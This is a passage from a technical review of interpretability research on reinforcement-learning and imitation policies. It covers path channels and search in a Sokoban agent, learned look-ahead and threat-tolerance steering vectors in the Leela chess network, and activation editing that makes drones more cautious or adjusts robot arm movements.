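The remedy in the path-channels paper was to multiply the weights that update and maintain this activity by a constant. The result can be sensitive to the choice of constant. Suppose, as a toy example, that each extension passes on 80% of the activity, so 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, remains after ten squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises the fraction passed on to 0.96, which leaves 66% after ten squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so the activity grows with distance and reaches about three times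 its original strength after ten squares. The real layers limit how large an activation can get, but scaling their weights can still turn a signal that fades into one they cannot remove.

The paper gives inconsistent values for the constant. The main text reports that a factor of 1.4 solved a 40 × 40 level, but the detailed appendix reports that 1.2 solved this level and extended the zigzag levels to 25 × 25. The appendix also shows a run with a factor of 1.4 on a 40 × 40 board in which the plan got stuck in a loop and the activity elsewhere became chaotic. The appendix is probably right, since an overly strong plan would resist the negative signals that normally erase blocked routes.

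The evidence comes from two families of specially built levels and includes no success rate on a varied collection of large boards. Scaling all the weights, or only those of the path channels, worked less well. Still, the edit made the agent more capable by letting it plan farther toward the same goal, and the researchers chose the weights based on their account of what those weights do.

### Single channels against sparse autoencoders

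Before identifying the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues also searched the network with SAEs. They trained one on each layer, with 16 to 64 times as many learned directions as the layer's 32 channels, and applied it to each square separately. For each square, the SAE set all but its few strongest directions to zero.

Every interpretable SAE feature found this way already had its own channel, and the single channels predicted the agent's next move better than the SAE features did. Among the complete results, the gap was widest for left moves, where the channel scored 85.1, the SAE feature 76.2, and a probe that combined all the channels 85.0. When the SAE feature was active, it was right 96.1% of the time, against 85.5% for the channel, but it caught only 63.2% of the left moves, against 84.6%. The limit on how many directions can be active at once may explain the missed moves, because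 stronger signals can displace a weak signal for the next move.

The channels did not always score higher than the SAE features. For the position of targets, an SAE feature scored 98.0 and the best channel 97.8, which is practically a tie. The comparison covers only prediction, and mostly features near the output. The researchers did not test whether clamping SAE features would steer the agent better or worse than editing the channels.

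### Does the agent search?

A plan is a sequence of future actions. Taufeeque and colleagues define search more narrowly, as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The edits suggest that the network has a plan that affects its actions. It is less clear whether the network also searches, and the three papers, which share one author, reach different conclusions.

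Bush and colleagues think the network does something very like search. They watched the decoded routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and change when they led nowhere. If the first plan sent two boxes to the same target, the network later gave one of them another target. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way round. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes used it but other times kept the old route.

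They also built levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent could solve at least half of these without extra steps standing still when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps when it was 14. This is consistent with a search that takes time to reach the far end, but equally consistent with the agent extending a single plan at a limited speed, without comparing alternatives.

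In their first paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They looked for a value attached to each plan and did not find one. A probe on a whole layer explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the network's value estimate, but a probe can do this by counting the squares the agent is going to visit. Every step reduces the reward by the same amount, so the length of the remaining route largely determines the value. Probes on single squares explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and the researchers found no sign that these were detecting the values of different plans. The number of extra steps the agent needed for a level also did not correlate with the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm. They note that the network could still be searching with a different method of evaluation.

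The path-channels paper takes the opposite view. It shows that the network represents competing routes at the same time, with one mechanism for discarding blocked routes and another for choosing between the rest. It argues that the activations in the path channels act as a kind of value, since targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. It therefore presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

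The value is the weakest part of this argument. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, it chose the shorter. A system that compared the routes' lengths would have chosen the shorter one both times. The network seems to choose whichever route connects first or most strongly, which is normally a short one because short routes take less time to build.

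It is reasonable to call this a search for routes, because the network develops alternatives and discards those that fail. There is much less evidence that it scores each plan by its expected outcome. If it did, a researcher could steer the agent by raising one plan's score. The only edits shown to work in this agent block a route, strengthen it or give it a head start.

This account does not yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent or an obstacle slightly can change the chosen route for no apparent reason. The path-channels paper found similar channels and weights in four more training runs, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one network. But all five networks had the same design, and a grid of convolutions is unusually well suited to representing routes on a board. A chess network also shows evidence of look-ahead, but its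 plans cannot be lines of activity from a box to a target.

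## Tracing future moves in a chess network

In chess, a plan also has to allow for an opponent's replies. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that a strong chess network represents the move it should play after the opponent's reply. Damaging this representation often makes the network less likely to find the right first move. It is much harder to show that an edit can make the network play a move the researcher has chosen.

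### A network that learns from a search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations. The network's policy output gives a probability for each legal move, and its value output gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

The search starts at the current position many times over and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for choosing each move along the way. The search takes the move with the highest

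Q + cP × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where P is the move's probability from the policy output, N is the number of earlier visits to the move, Q is the average value of the positions found below it, and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose that c is 1.5 and the search has made 16 visits, 14 to a quiet move and 2 to a sacrifice. If the quiet move has P = 0.6 and Q = 0.1, it scores 0.1 + 0.24 = 0.34. If the sacrifice has P = 0.05 and Q = 0.7, it scores 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The next visit goes to the sacrifice, although the policy output gave it a low probability.

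The engine generates its training games by playing against itself. For each position in these games, the policy output learns to match each move's share of the visits, and the value output learns to match the result of the game. If the sacrifice gets 90 of 100 visits, its target probability is 0.9. The policy output therefore learns to produce in a single pass what the search found by trying continuations. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network.

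Programmers wrote the search to look ahead, so look-ahead in the whole engine would not show whether the network itself looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore removed the search and used only the network's policy output. A slightly smaller Leela network plays without search on the chess site Lichess and has a rating above 2600, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. From here on, "Leela" means the network alone.

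Leela is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate vector of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which copy information between squares. Each head computes 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, that set how much one square's vector takes from the other's. The final score of a move depends only on the vectors of the squares where it starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might also store information about future moves in the vectors of the squares involved.

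### Hard puzzles and small changes to the board

In the chess studies, a "move" is one player's turn, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook from d4 to h4 for checkmate. The first move gives up a knight, which makes sense only because of the checkmate on the third.

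The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and used a much smaller chess network to find the difficult ones. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, or if Leela gave less than 50% to any of them. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move was predictable in principle. This left 22,500 puzzles. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there.

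To supply activations for patching, the researchers generated a few hundred variants of each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept variants that lowered Leela's probability for the original best move to less than 10% but hardly changed the small network's output, then picked the one that changed that output least. Such a change affects Leela's choice for reasons that the small network misses, which are more likely to involve look-ahead. By contrast, a pawn that simply attacks the best move's landing square would usually affect both networks.

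They then patched the variant's activations into the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the change in the log odds of the correct first move, where

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the knight puzzle, the variant differed from the original board only at h6. As expected, patching h6 had the largest effect in an early layer. In a middle layer, the largest effect came from patching h4, where the rook will deliver checkmate, and in a late layer, from patching g6, where the knight lands.

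The same pattern appeared across the whole set. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. As a demanding comparison, the researchers took the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the changed square and the first move's landing square. The average reduction was 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, so they may be partly specific to sacrifices.

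### From the third move back to the first

Information about h4 can affect the choice of the knight move only if some part of the network carries it to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time and found that L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

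Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, though still a minority. A reduction of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% down to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. When the reply lands on a different square, however, zeroing the other weights has the larger effect.

Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. The researchers identified 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that will move there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

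They also trained a probe to find the third move. It takes the vector h₁ of the square where the first move lands and gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁)

where U and V are learned matrices, plus a learned constant. This copies the way an attention head compares two squares. After layer 12, the probe picked the right landing square for the third move with 92% accuracy. On a copy of Leela with random weights, where it could still use the position of the pieces, the same kind of probe reached 15%. The high figure partly reflects the choice of puzzles, since Leela solves all of them and the replies are mostly forced.

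### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the player's third and fourth moves, which are the fifth and seventh in the line. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh's had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one on a random network, so seven moves seems to be close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

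The size of the effect depended on the preceding moves. It tended to be largest when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player's next move went elsewhere, and smallest when the player recaptured. The pattern was similar for the third and fifth moves and weaker for the seventh, which suggests that Leela uses some of the same mechanisms at different depths. L12H12 mattered most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, mattered more in other lines.

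Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line per puzzle. To find out whether Leela also represents alternatives, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and both had a clear continuation. Only 609 met all the conditions, and the published comparisons use between 36 and 111 puzzles each. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The third move therefore seems to support its own line in particular, so that each line becomes less likely when its continuation looks worse.

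This is reasonable evidence that Leela represents two lines at once. Cruz acknowledges that the evidence does not distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces makes a knight sacrifice strong, and it might store the key square of that pattern without working through the moves.

### Damaging a line and choosing another

The edits to future moves so far were meant to remove information, and the researchers measured their effect mainly by the change in the log odds of a particular first move. A large reduction shows that Leela needed the information, but it does not show whether Leela's move changes, or to what. For example, a reduction of 1.88 lowers a probability of 90% to 58%, so the correct move remains the most likely.

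Cruz's puzzles with two lines come closest to redirecting Leela, but the result has a simple explanation that involves no steering towards anything. Suppose that moves A and B have equal scores and 50% probability each. If patching lowers B's score by 1, then A's probability becomes

1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73

although the edit did nothing to support A. Damage is enough to redirect an agent that has only one other serious option, as in the Sokoban levels with two routes. In most chess positions there are many other moves, and the researcher cannot choose which of them will benefit.

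Patching the last layer can favour a particular move more directly. Cruz noticed that one more square became important in that layer, usually the landing square of the move Leela preferred in the altered position. Copying that square's activations probably also copies that move's score. But like the next-action edits in Sokoban, this patch comes too late to change the plan.

A proper test of steering would use two positions with the same pieces available but different winning lines. The researcher would copy the middle-layer activations for the future move from one position to the other, then count how often Leela plays the first move of the copied line. This test, which should be possible with existing tools, would show whether the representation of a future move can produce a first move as well as being necessary for one.

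### Solutions that disappear in the last layer

Even a successful edit to the look-ahead might not change the move, because Leela sometimes computes the right line and then plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues found this with a version of the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps that the policy output depends on, and recorded the move probabilities.

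Leela normally gets better with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the policy from the second-to-last layer reached a rating of 1670 and the full network 2268. But in some puzzles an earlier layer had the correct move on top and the final output did not. The researchers call these "forgotten" puzzles, and found 8,648 of them under roughly the same selection rules that gave 23,601 solved ones. In this example, the correct move is a rook sacrifice on g4 that wins easily:

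| Move | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4 | 71.7% | 88.0% | 61.0% | 12.1% |
| Rook to f1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 16.9% | 40.4% |
| Rook to h1 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 5.0% | 23.0% |

The two rook moves that overtake the sacrifice keep the material and lead to a roughly equal game. This is typical of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of which involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead.

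Leela's early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are captures, so an early layer might rank the right move first just because it is a capture. In the example, the rook capture already ranked first in layer 4, well before the layers where patching the third move matters most. To check whether look-ahead had contributed, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues, this time on the forgotten puzzles.

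The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers, and cutting the weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The edits had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles. The researchers attribute this to the correct move's lower starting probability.

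These tests do not show whether the earlier layers needed look-ahead to rank the correct move first. To check, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still preferred the correct move. Cutting the one weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights and 5.8% when they cut only the largest of those. Also cutting the corresponding weight in a head of layer 13 raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for the correct answer in a substantial minority of these puzzles. The true share is probably higher, because the information can reach the first move's square by other paths. Still, the claim that look-ahead runs normally is better supported for the set as a whole than for any one puzzle.

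In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last set of attention heads, until the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, replaces it. The later heads and layers therefore received the result of the look-ahead, but other influences on the score outweighed it. Strengthening the future move in layer 10 might, for example, raise the probability of the correct first move from 2% to 10%. Leela would still play another move, even though the log odds would rise by 1.7, nearly as much as they fell in the patching experiments.

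The training objective does not seem to cause these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles to see what the policy output would have been trained to match if these positions had come up in training. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. They suggest that Leela learned a general preference for safe play, which is right in most games, and applies it to rare positions where it is wrong. In the complete engine, search with a budget of 128 positions corrects most of these mistakes, finding the right move in 92.0% of forgotten puzzles.

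### Steering Leela towards risk

If a preference for safety causes the override, weakening that preference should bring back the lost solutions. Sandmann and colleagues took their measure of safety from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation adds up handwritten terms for things such as king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues had already trained linear probes to read these terms from AlphaZero's activations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people could learn. Sandmann and colleagues instead wanted to know how much Leela's choice of moves favours each concept.

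For a concept c, they calculated the average change that a move would bring if Leela picked moves at random according to its own probabilities π:

preference for c = Σ π(m) × [c(after move m) − c(before)]

Suppose a sacrifice would increase the player's threats by 40 points and has a probability of 0.25, while all other moves leave the threats unchanged. The preference for threats is then 0.25 × 40 = 10. In Leela's later layers, the preferences for protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats grew, while the preference for attacking declined.

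The gradient of this preference gives the direction in activation space that increases the preference fastest. The researchers averaged the gradient over all squares in 10,000 positions from ordinary games to get a vector that did not depend on the puzzles. They then added this vector to the activations at every square, varying the layer, strength and sign.

The best edit made Leela's choice of moves less sensitive to the opponent's threats. The researchers subtracted a vector in layer 13, the second-to-last, that was half as long as the layer's average activation vector. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The result was almost the same when the researchers chose the edit's strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other.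 Fifty random vectors tested in the same way had much less effect. The edit also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose it.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the override. But the edited network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit did more than uncover hidden solutions. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive (98.3% of those to forgotten puzzles begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice), so any edit that favours such moves should help. Sandmann and colleagues examined 31 concepts and found that those more closely tied to particular types of move tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. The vector for the opponent's threats worked considerably better than this relationship predicts, so the type of move explains only part of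 the effect.

An edit in layer 2 that favoured attacks on the opponent's king worked almost as well, and with it the network solved 92.1% of the general puzzles. In the forgotten puzzles that the edit recovered, the correct move's probability changed little through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer. Although the edit acted early, it apparently worked by weakening the override rather than by improving the look-ahead.

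Unlike the patching experiments, this method steers Leela toward a chosen style of play. The vector is the same for every square and every position, so it cannot carry information about which move to make. Greater tolerance for threats could favour the sacrifice on g4 in the rook puzzle only because other parts of Leela had already identified it.

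## Steering robot policies during movement

A robot policy sends commands many times a second as the robot moves, whereas a chess position stays the same while a network chooses its move. An edit that helps a robot at one moment may therefore do harm a second later. Most studies of editing robot policies use policies that learned by copying demonstrations, but at least one uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

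### Making drones more cautious

Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Activation Editing*, edited a policy that flies small four-rotor drones through a room full of obstacles. An earlier project had trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method, rewarding progress towards the goal and penalising collisions and near misses. Each drone runs its own copy of the network. The input is the drone's state, the relative positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours, and a 3 × 3 grid of distances to nearby obstacles. The output is the thrust of each rotor.

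The edit acts on a layer of 30 activations, with separate groups for the drone itself, its neighbours and the obstacles. A small classifier first labels the activations as safe or unsafe. Das and colleagues trained it on recorded flights, counting activations as unsafe if a collision followed within 250 steps. The classifier was about 98% accurate.

After three unsafe labels in a row, a second network replaces the activations for neighbours and obstacles with its prediction of what they will be ten steps later if the drone is about to crash. This second network learned only from the moments before collisions. The policy then responds as if the danger were closer and starts to avoid it sooner. As with the false cheese in the maze agent, the edit changes what the policy network represents about its surroundings, and the policy still determines the response.

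Das and colleagues tested the edit on 2,600 simulated layouts with eight drones, all chosen because the unedited policy had at least one collision there. They also tried other ways of replacing the unsafe activations:

| Replacement | Collisions | Runs without collisions | Drones reaching the goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 | 58% |
| Predicted activations | 583 | 2,175 | 64% |
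| Similar activations from recorded crashes | 2,678 | 1,307 | 61% |
| Activations with edited SAE features | 2,896 | 1,320 | 62% |
| Activations compressed and rebuilt (UMAP) | 3,766 | 491 | 59% |

The predicted activations cut collisions by 90% and made 83.7% of the runs collision-free. Any edit would probably have achieved some of this. The simulator was deterministic and the unedited policy crashed on every layout, so even an arbitrary change of path would sometimes have avoided a crash. The last row supports this, since compressing the activations removed a third of the collisions without exaggerating danger. A random edit of equal size would have been a useful control. The researchers did restore the simulator's random noise in a second test on the same layouts and found similar improvements. They say the edit rarely triggers on flights that were already safe, but the 90% reduction applies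 only to layouts where the policy had failed.

The effect on task completion is harder to judge. The success rate rose by six percentage points, much less than the collision rate fell. If 83.7% of runs had no collision but only 64% of drones reached their goal without one, then at least 19.7% of the drones avoided every collision and still did not arrive. The edit may have made some of them too cautious. But just as many drones may have avoided collisions without arriving before the edit, and the published success rate can't rule this out because it combines arriving with not colliding.

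The edit worked only within narrow limits. When Das and colleagues also replaced the activations for the drone's own state, collisions rose to 67,951, presumably because the policy could no longer stabilise the drone. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of ten gave 60,547 collisions. They seem to have chosen the best settings on the same 2,600 layouts used for the main result, which makes that result slightly optimistic. With the edit, groups of up to four physical drones avoided obstacles that the unedited policy hit, but these were demonstrations without success rates.

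### Policies that copy demonstrations

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers start with a network trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. The network learns to reproduce the recorded actions without receiving a reward, a method called imitation learning.

VLAs differ in how they produce movements. OpenVLA represents each movement as seven tokens, which it generates the way a language model generates text. In π0.5, a vision-language backbone processes the images and the instruction, and a second network called the action expert generates a short sequence of movements.

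All the VLAs in the studies below learned by imitation, so the experiments can show whether a network's features control its movements, but not whether training on reward produces features for goals. Imitators have also mostly encountered situations that their demonstrators got into, so an edit that takes the robot outside those situations may do more damage than it would in a reinforcement-learning agent, which has practised recovering from its own mistakes.

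### Naming neurons by the words they promote

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found features without any robot data. Each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward step, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on the current input, and wᵢ is a vector that stays the same for every input. Multiplying wᵢ by the matrix that normally produces the network's word scores gives a list of the words the neuron makes more likely. A neuron with words such as "slow" and "slowly" at the top of its list counts as a "slow" neuron. Häon and colleagues checked random samples of neurons before and after robot training and found recognisable patterns at similar rates, even though the trained policy outputs only movements.

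To steer the robot, Häon and colleagues set the activations of a group of such neurons to a constant. They first tried this with OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The "fast" neurons produced movements 27.73% larger on average than the "slow" ones. Depending on the number of neurons and the constant, the effect ranged from 1.42 standard deviations in the expected direction to 0.09 in the opposite direction.

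For the physical tests, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter VLA, π0-FAST, on demonstrations that varied in speed or in how high the arm lifted an object. The training data did not label these variations. Over ten attempts with each edit, activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts, while activating the "high" neurons or random neurons made little difference. Because random neurons had little effect, the result for "low" probably depends on the choice of neurons.

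The results for speed looked similar, with a clear effect for "slow" and almost none for "fast". At each step of this test, the researchers computed the action each edit would produce but had the robot execute only the unedited action, so that they could compare the edits on the same inputs. The test therefore shows that the "slow" edit shortens the next movement, but not that the robot can finish the task slowly.

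### When each action changes the next observation

If the robot carries out an edited action, the next camera image is different, and the policy responds to that image while the edit is still active, so the result depends on how the policy reacts to its own altered behaviour.

Suppose an edit adds 1 cm to every upward movement, and the policy corrects half of any excess height it detects. The arm is 1 cm too high after the first step, 1.5 cm after the second and 1.75 cm after the third, and the excess levels off at 2 cm. A policy that makes no correction would leave the arm 20 cm too high after twenty steps. A third policy might respond to the extra height as if the arm had already picked up the object, and continue the task without it. Measuring the edit's effect on a single action would not distinguish these three policies.

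In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of a middle layer of OpenVLA with an SAE's reconstruction. Success on LIBERO fell from 68% to zero, even though the reconstruction preserved 99.9% of the variation. In the failed runs, the robot typically stopped moving, so the next image was the same as the last one and the policy again produced almost no movement. When the same was done to the action expert and backbone of π0.5, success stayed above 95%. Jin and colleagues suggest that π0.5 tolerates small errors better because its movements are continuous, while OpenVLA has to choose each one from a fixed set of values.

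### The smallest correction into a target range

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested edits to π0.5 while the robot was moving, both in LIBERO and on a physical arm. Their method adjusts the size of each edit based on the model's current activations.

A transformer keeps one activation vector for each token, which can be a patch of the image or part of a word. Let x be the average of these vectors in one layer. A linear probe, which the researchers call an observer, estimates a feature such as the height of a lift:

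y = w · x + b

The user chooses a range from y_min to y_max. The controller then adds the smallest vector u that brings the estimate into this range:

u = (y_max − y) w / ‖w‖² if y is too high

u = (y_min − y) w / ‖w‖² if y is too low

u = 0 otherwise

This is the formula that Taufeeque and colleagues used in Sokoban, with an upper limit as well as a lower one.

The controller adds u to every token's vector. This shifts the average with the smallest total edit, measured by squared length, because changing fewer tokens would require a larger one. With two tokens, shifting both by 1 moves the average as much as shifting one by 2, but the squared length is 1² + 1² = 2 instead of 2² = 4.

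In tests of grasping and choosing objects, the correction did better than changing the instruction or activating neurons with the method of Häon and colleagues. The table gives the share of attempts with the preferred outcome:

| Preferred outcome | No edit | Changed instruction | Word-based neurons | Linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
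| Grip a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The last two results are impressive for a physical robot, but they show control over only one choice in one scene, and 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the observers to the same 50 attempts they used to calculate the "no edit" rates, so an observer may have learned which object the arm was approaching and nothing about safety. They also didn't compare the edits with edits of equal size in a random direction.

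The grasping results show that being able to read a feature is not enough to control it reliably. The robot still used the wrong grip in about a quarter of attempts, even though the formula guarantees that the observer's estimate falls within the chosen range.

Editing activations is also unnecessary for some purposes. In a simulated test, Buurmeijer and colleagues tried to make the arm lift an object less than 10 cm or more than 20 cm. Correcting the activations helped considerably, but limiting the movement commands directly also worked well. Limiting commands can't control which object the arm chooses, because no single command determines that choice.

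### Adjusting the strength by feedback

The linear correction responds to the network's activations, not to what the robot has done. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) measured the arm's height or speed at every step and adjusted the strength of the edit accordingly. They worked mainly with OpenVLA and used a version of the word-based method to select ten neurons related to movement.

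Their simpler controller is a standard one in engineering, known as PID (proportional, integral, derivative). If eₜ is the difference between the target and the measured value at step t, the strength is

αₜ = 4eₜ + 0.5(e₀ + … + eₜ) + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

with limits of 0 and 20. The first term responds to the current error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Suppose that the arm is 0.5 m too low, the errors so far add up to 1.2 m, and the error has just shrunk by 0.1 m. The strength is then 2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.5.

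The other controller is a small network that sets a separate strength for each neuron. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, using one reward for height or speed and another for completing the task. The robot policy did not change, so this method still edits a policy trained by imitation.

Babu and colleagues report that a strong fixed edit ruins the task while both controllers preserve it. This is true, but averaging their figures over four groups of LIBERO tasks shows a problem:

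| Edit | Success, height edit | Average height | Success, speed edit | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 79.2 cm | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed, strength 5 | 70.8% | 79.1 cm | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed, strength 10 | 71.3% | 79.0 cm | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed, strength 20 | 27.4% | 75.6 cm | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID | 71.0% | 79.1 cm | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 78.7 cm | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

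The edits were meant to raise the arm and speed it up, with targets of twice the starting height and 30 cm/s. Neither controller noticeably changed average height or speed, and they preserved task success at least partly because they hardly steered the robot. A fixed strength of 5 did about as well as PID on every measure, and the strongest fixed edit lowered both height and speed. Babu and colleagues argue that averages hide the effect because the arm spends much of its time low or still while handling objects. But their alternative measures, which count only height or speed above a threshold, also rose in some groups of tasks and fell in others.

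The evidence is better on another set of simulated tasks, based on a collection of robot recordings called BridgeData V2. The learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s, while the success rate rose from 40% to 48.9%. Editing at a fixed strength of 20 raised the speed to 25.2 cm/s but cut the success rate to 14.9%. The paper gives no results for weaker fixed edits on these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the controller's advantage comes from feedback and how much from a milder edit.

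The learned controller probably raised success rates because it was rewarded for completing the task. Babu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task, in effect applying a small amount of reinforcement learning through ten neurons. On LIBERO, this improved success without making the arm move higher or faster.

### Removing single features

SAEs offer another way to find features in these policies, and the results depend heavily on which part of the network the researchers edit. Jin and colleagues first found key moments in the arm's path, such as the points where it grasps or releases an object. They grouped similar moments into events and ranked SAE features by how sharply their activity changed around them. They then set the top features to zero, one at a time, in two imitation-trained policies:

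| Edited part | Success without edit | Event-related feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | 0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, removing event-related features lowered success by 19 points, while removing random features had no effect. Removing features chosen for one task lowered success on other tasks by nearly the same amount, so these features probably take part in movements that many tasks share.

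Removing any single feature from the backbone of π0.5 had little effect. This may be because several features carry the same information, or because the action expert doesn't need that information. In the action expert, removing one highly ranked feature usually made the robot fail almost every time. Removing features ranked highly by average activity alone had the same effect, so these failures reveal little about what each feature represents.

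*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found a similar division across five imitation-trained VLAs. In most layers of π0.5's action expert and the corresponding part of GR00T N1.5, at least 40% of the tested feature-task combinations lowered success by at least 50 points. In almost every layer of the other three policies, fewer than 10% did. Network size did not explain the difference.

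Changing a feature's strength can be more useful than removing it. Jin and colleagues multiplied single features in the action expert by 1.5 and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. One feature raised the lift by 6.1 cm and another, on a different task, by 7.2 cm, and the robot completed the task in all 50 attempts. These were the best of six features tested on each task. The 6.1 cm feature came from the random sample, not the event ranking, so features that the ranking doesn't pick out can still be useful for steering movement.

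Jin and colleagues instructed π0.5, running on a physical robot, to approach either red or yellow poker chips, and then weakened selected features. The more they suppressed features in the last layer of the action expert, the farther the arm ended up from the target chips. The effect was less consistent in earlier layers. The researchers could disrupt the robot's response to the instruction but could not yet control which colour it approached.

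Editing SAE features on the drones removed about half of the collisions, far fewer than using the predicted activations did. Das and colleagues suspect some of the features also encoded the drone's own motion.

### Replaying one task in the middle of another

Grant and colleagues also made a much larger edit, in which they recorded the activations of π0.5 during one task and copied them into the network at every step of another task. If the activations represent a task such as "put the bowl on the plate", the robot should find the relevant objects in the new scene. If they represent a fixed path, the robot should repeat its movements from the first task.

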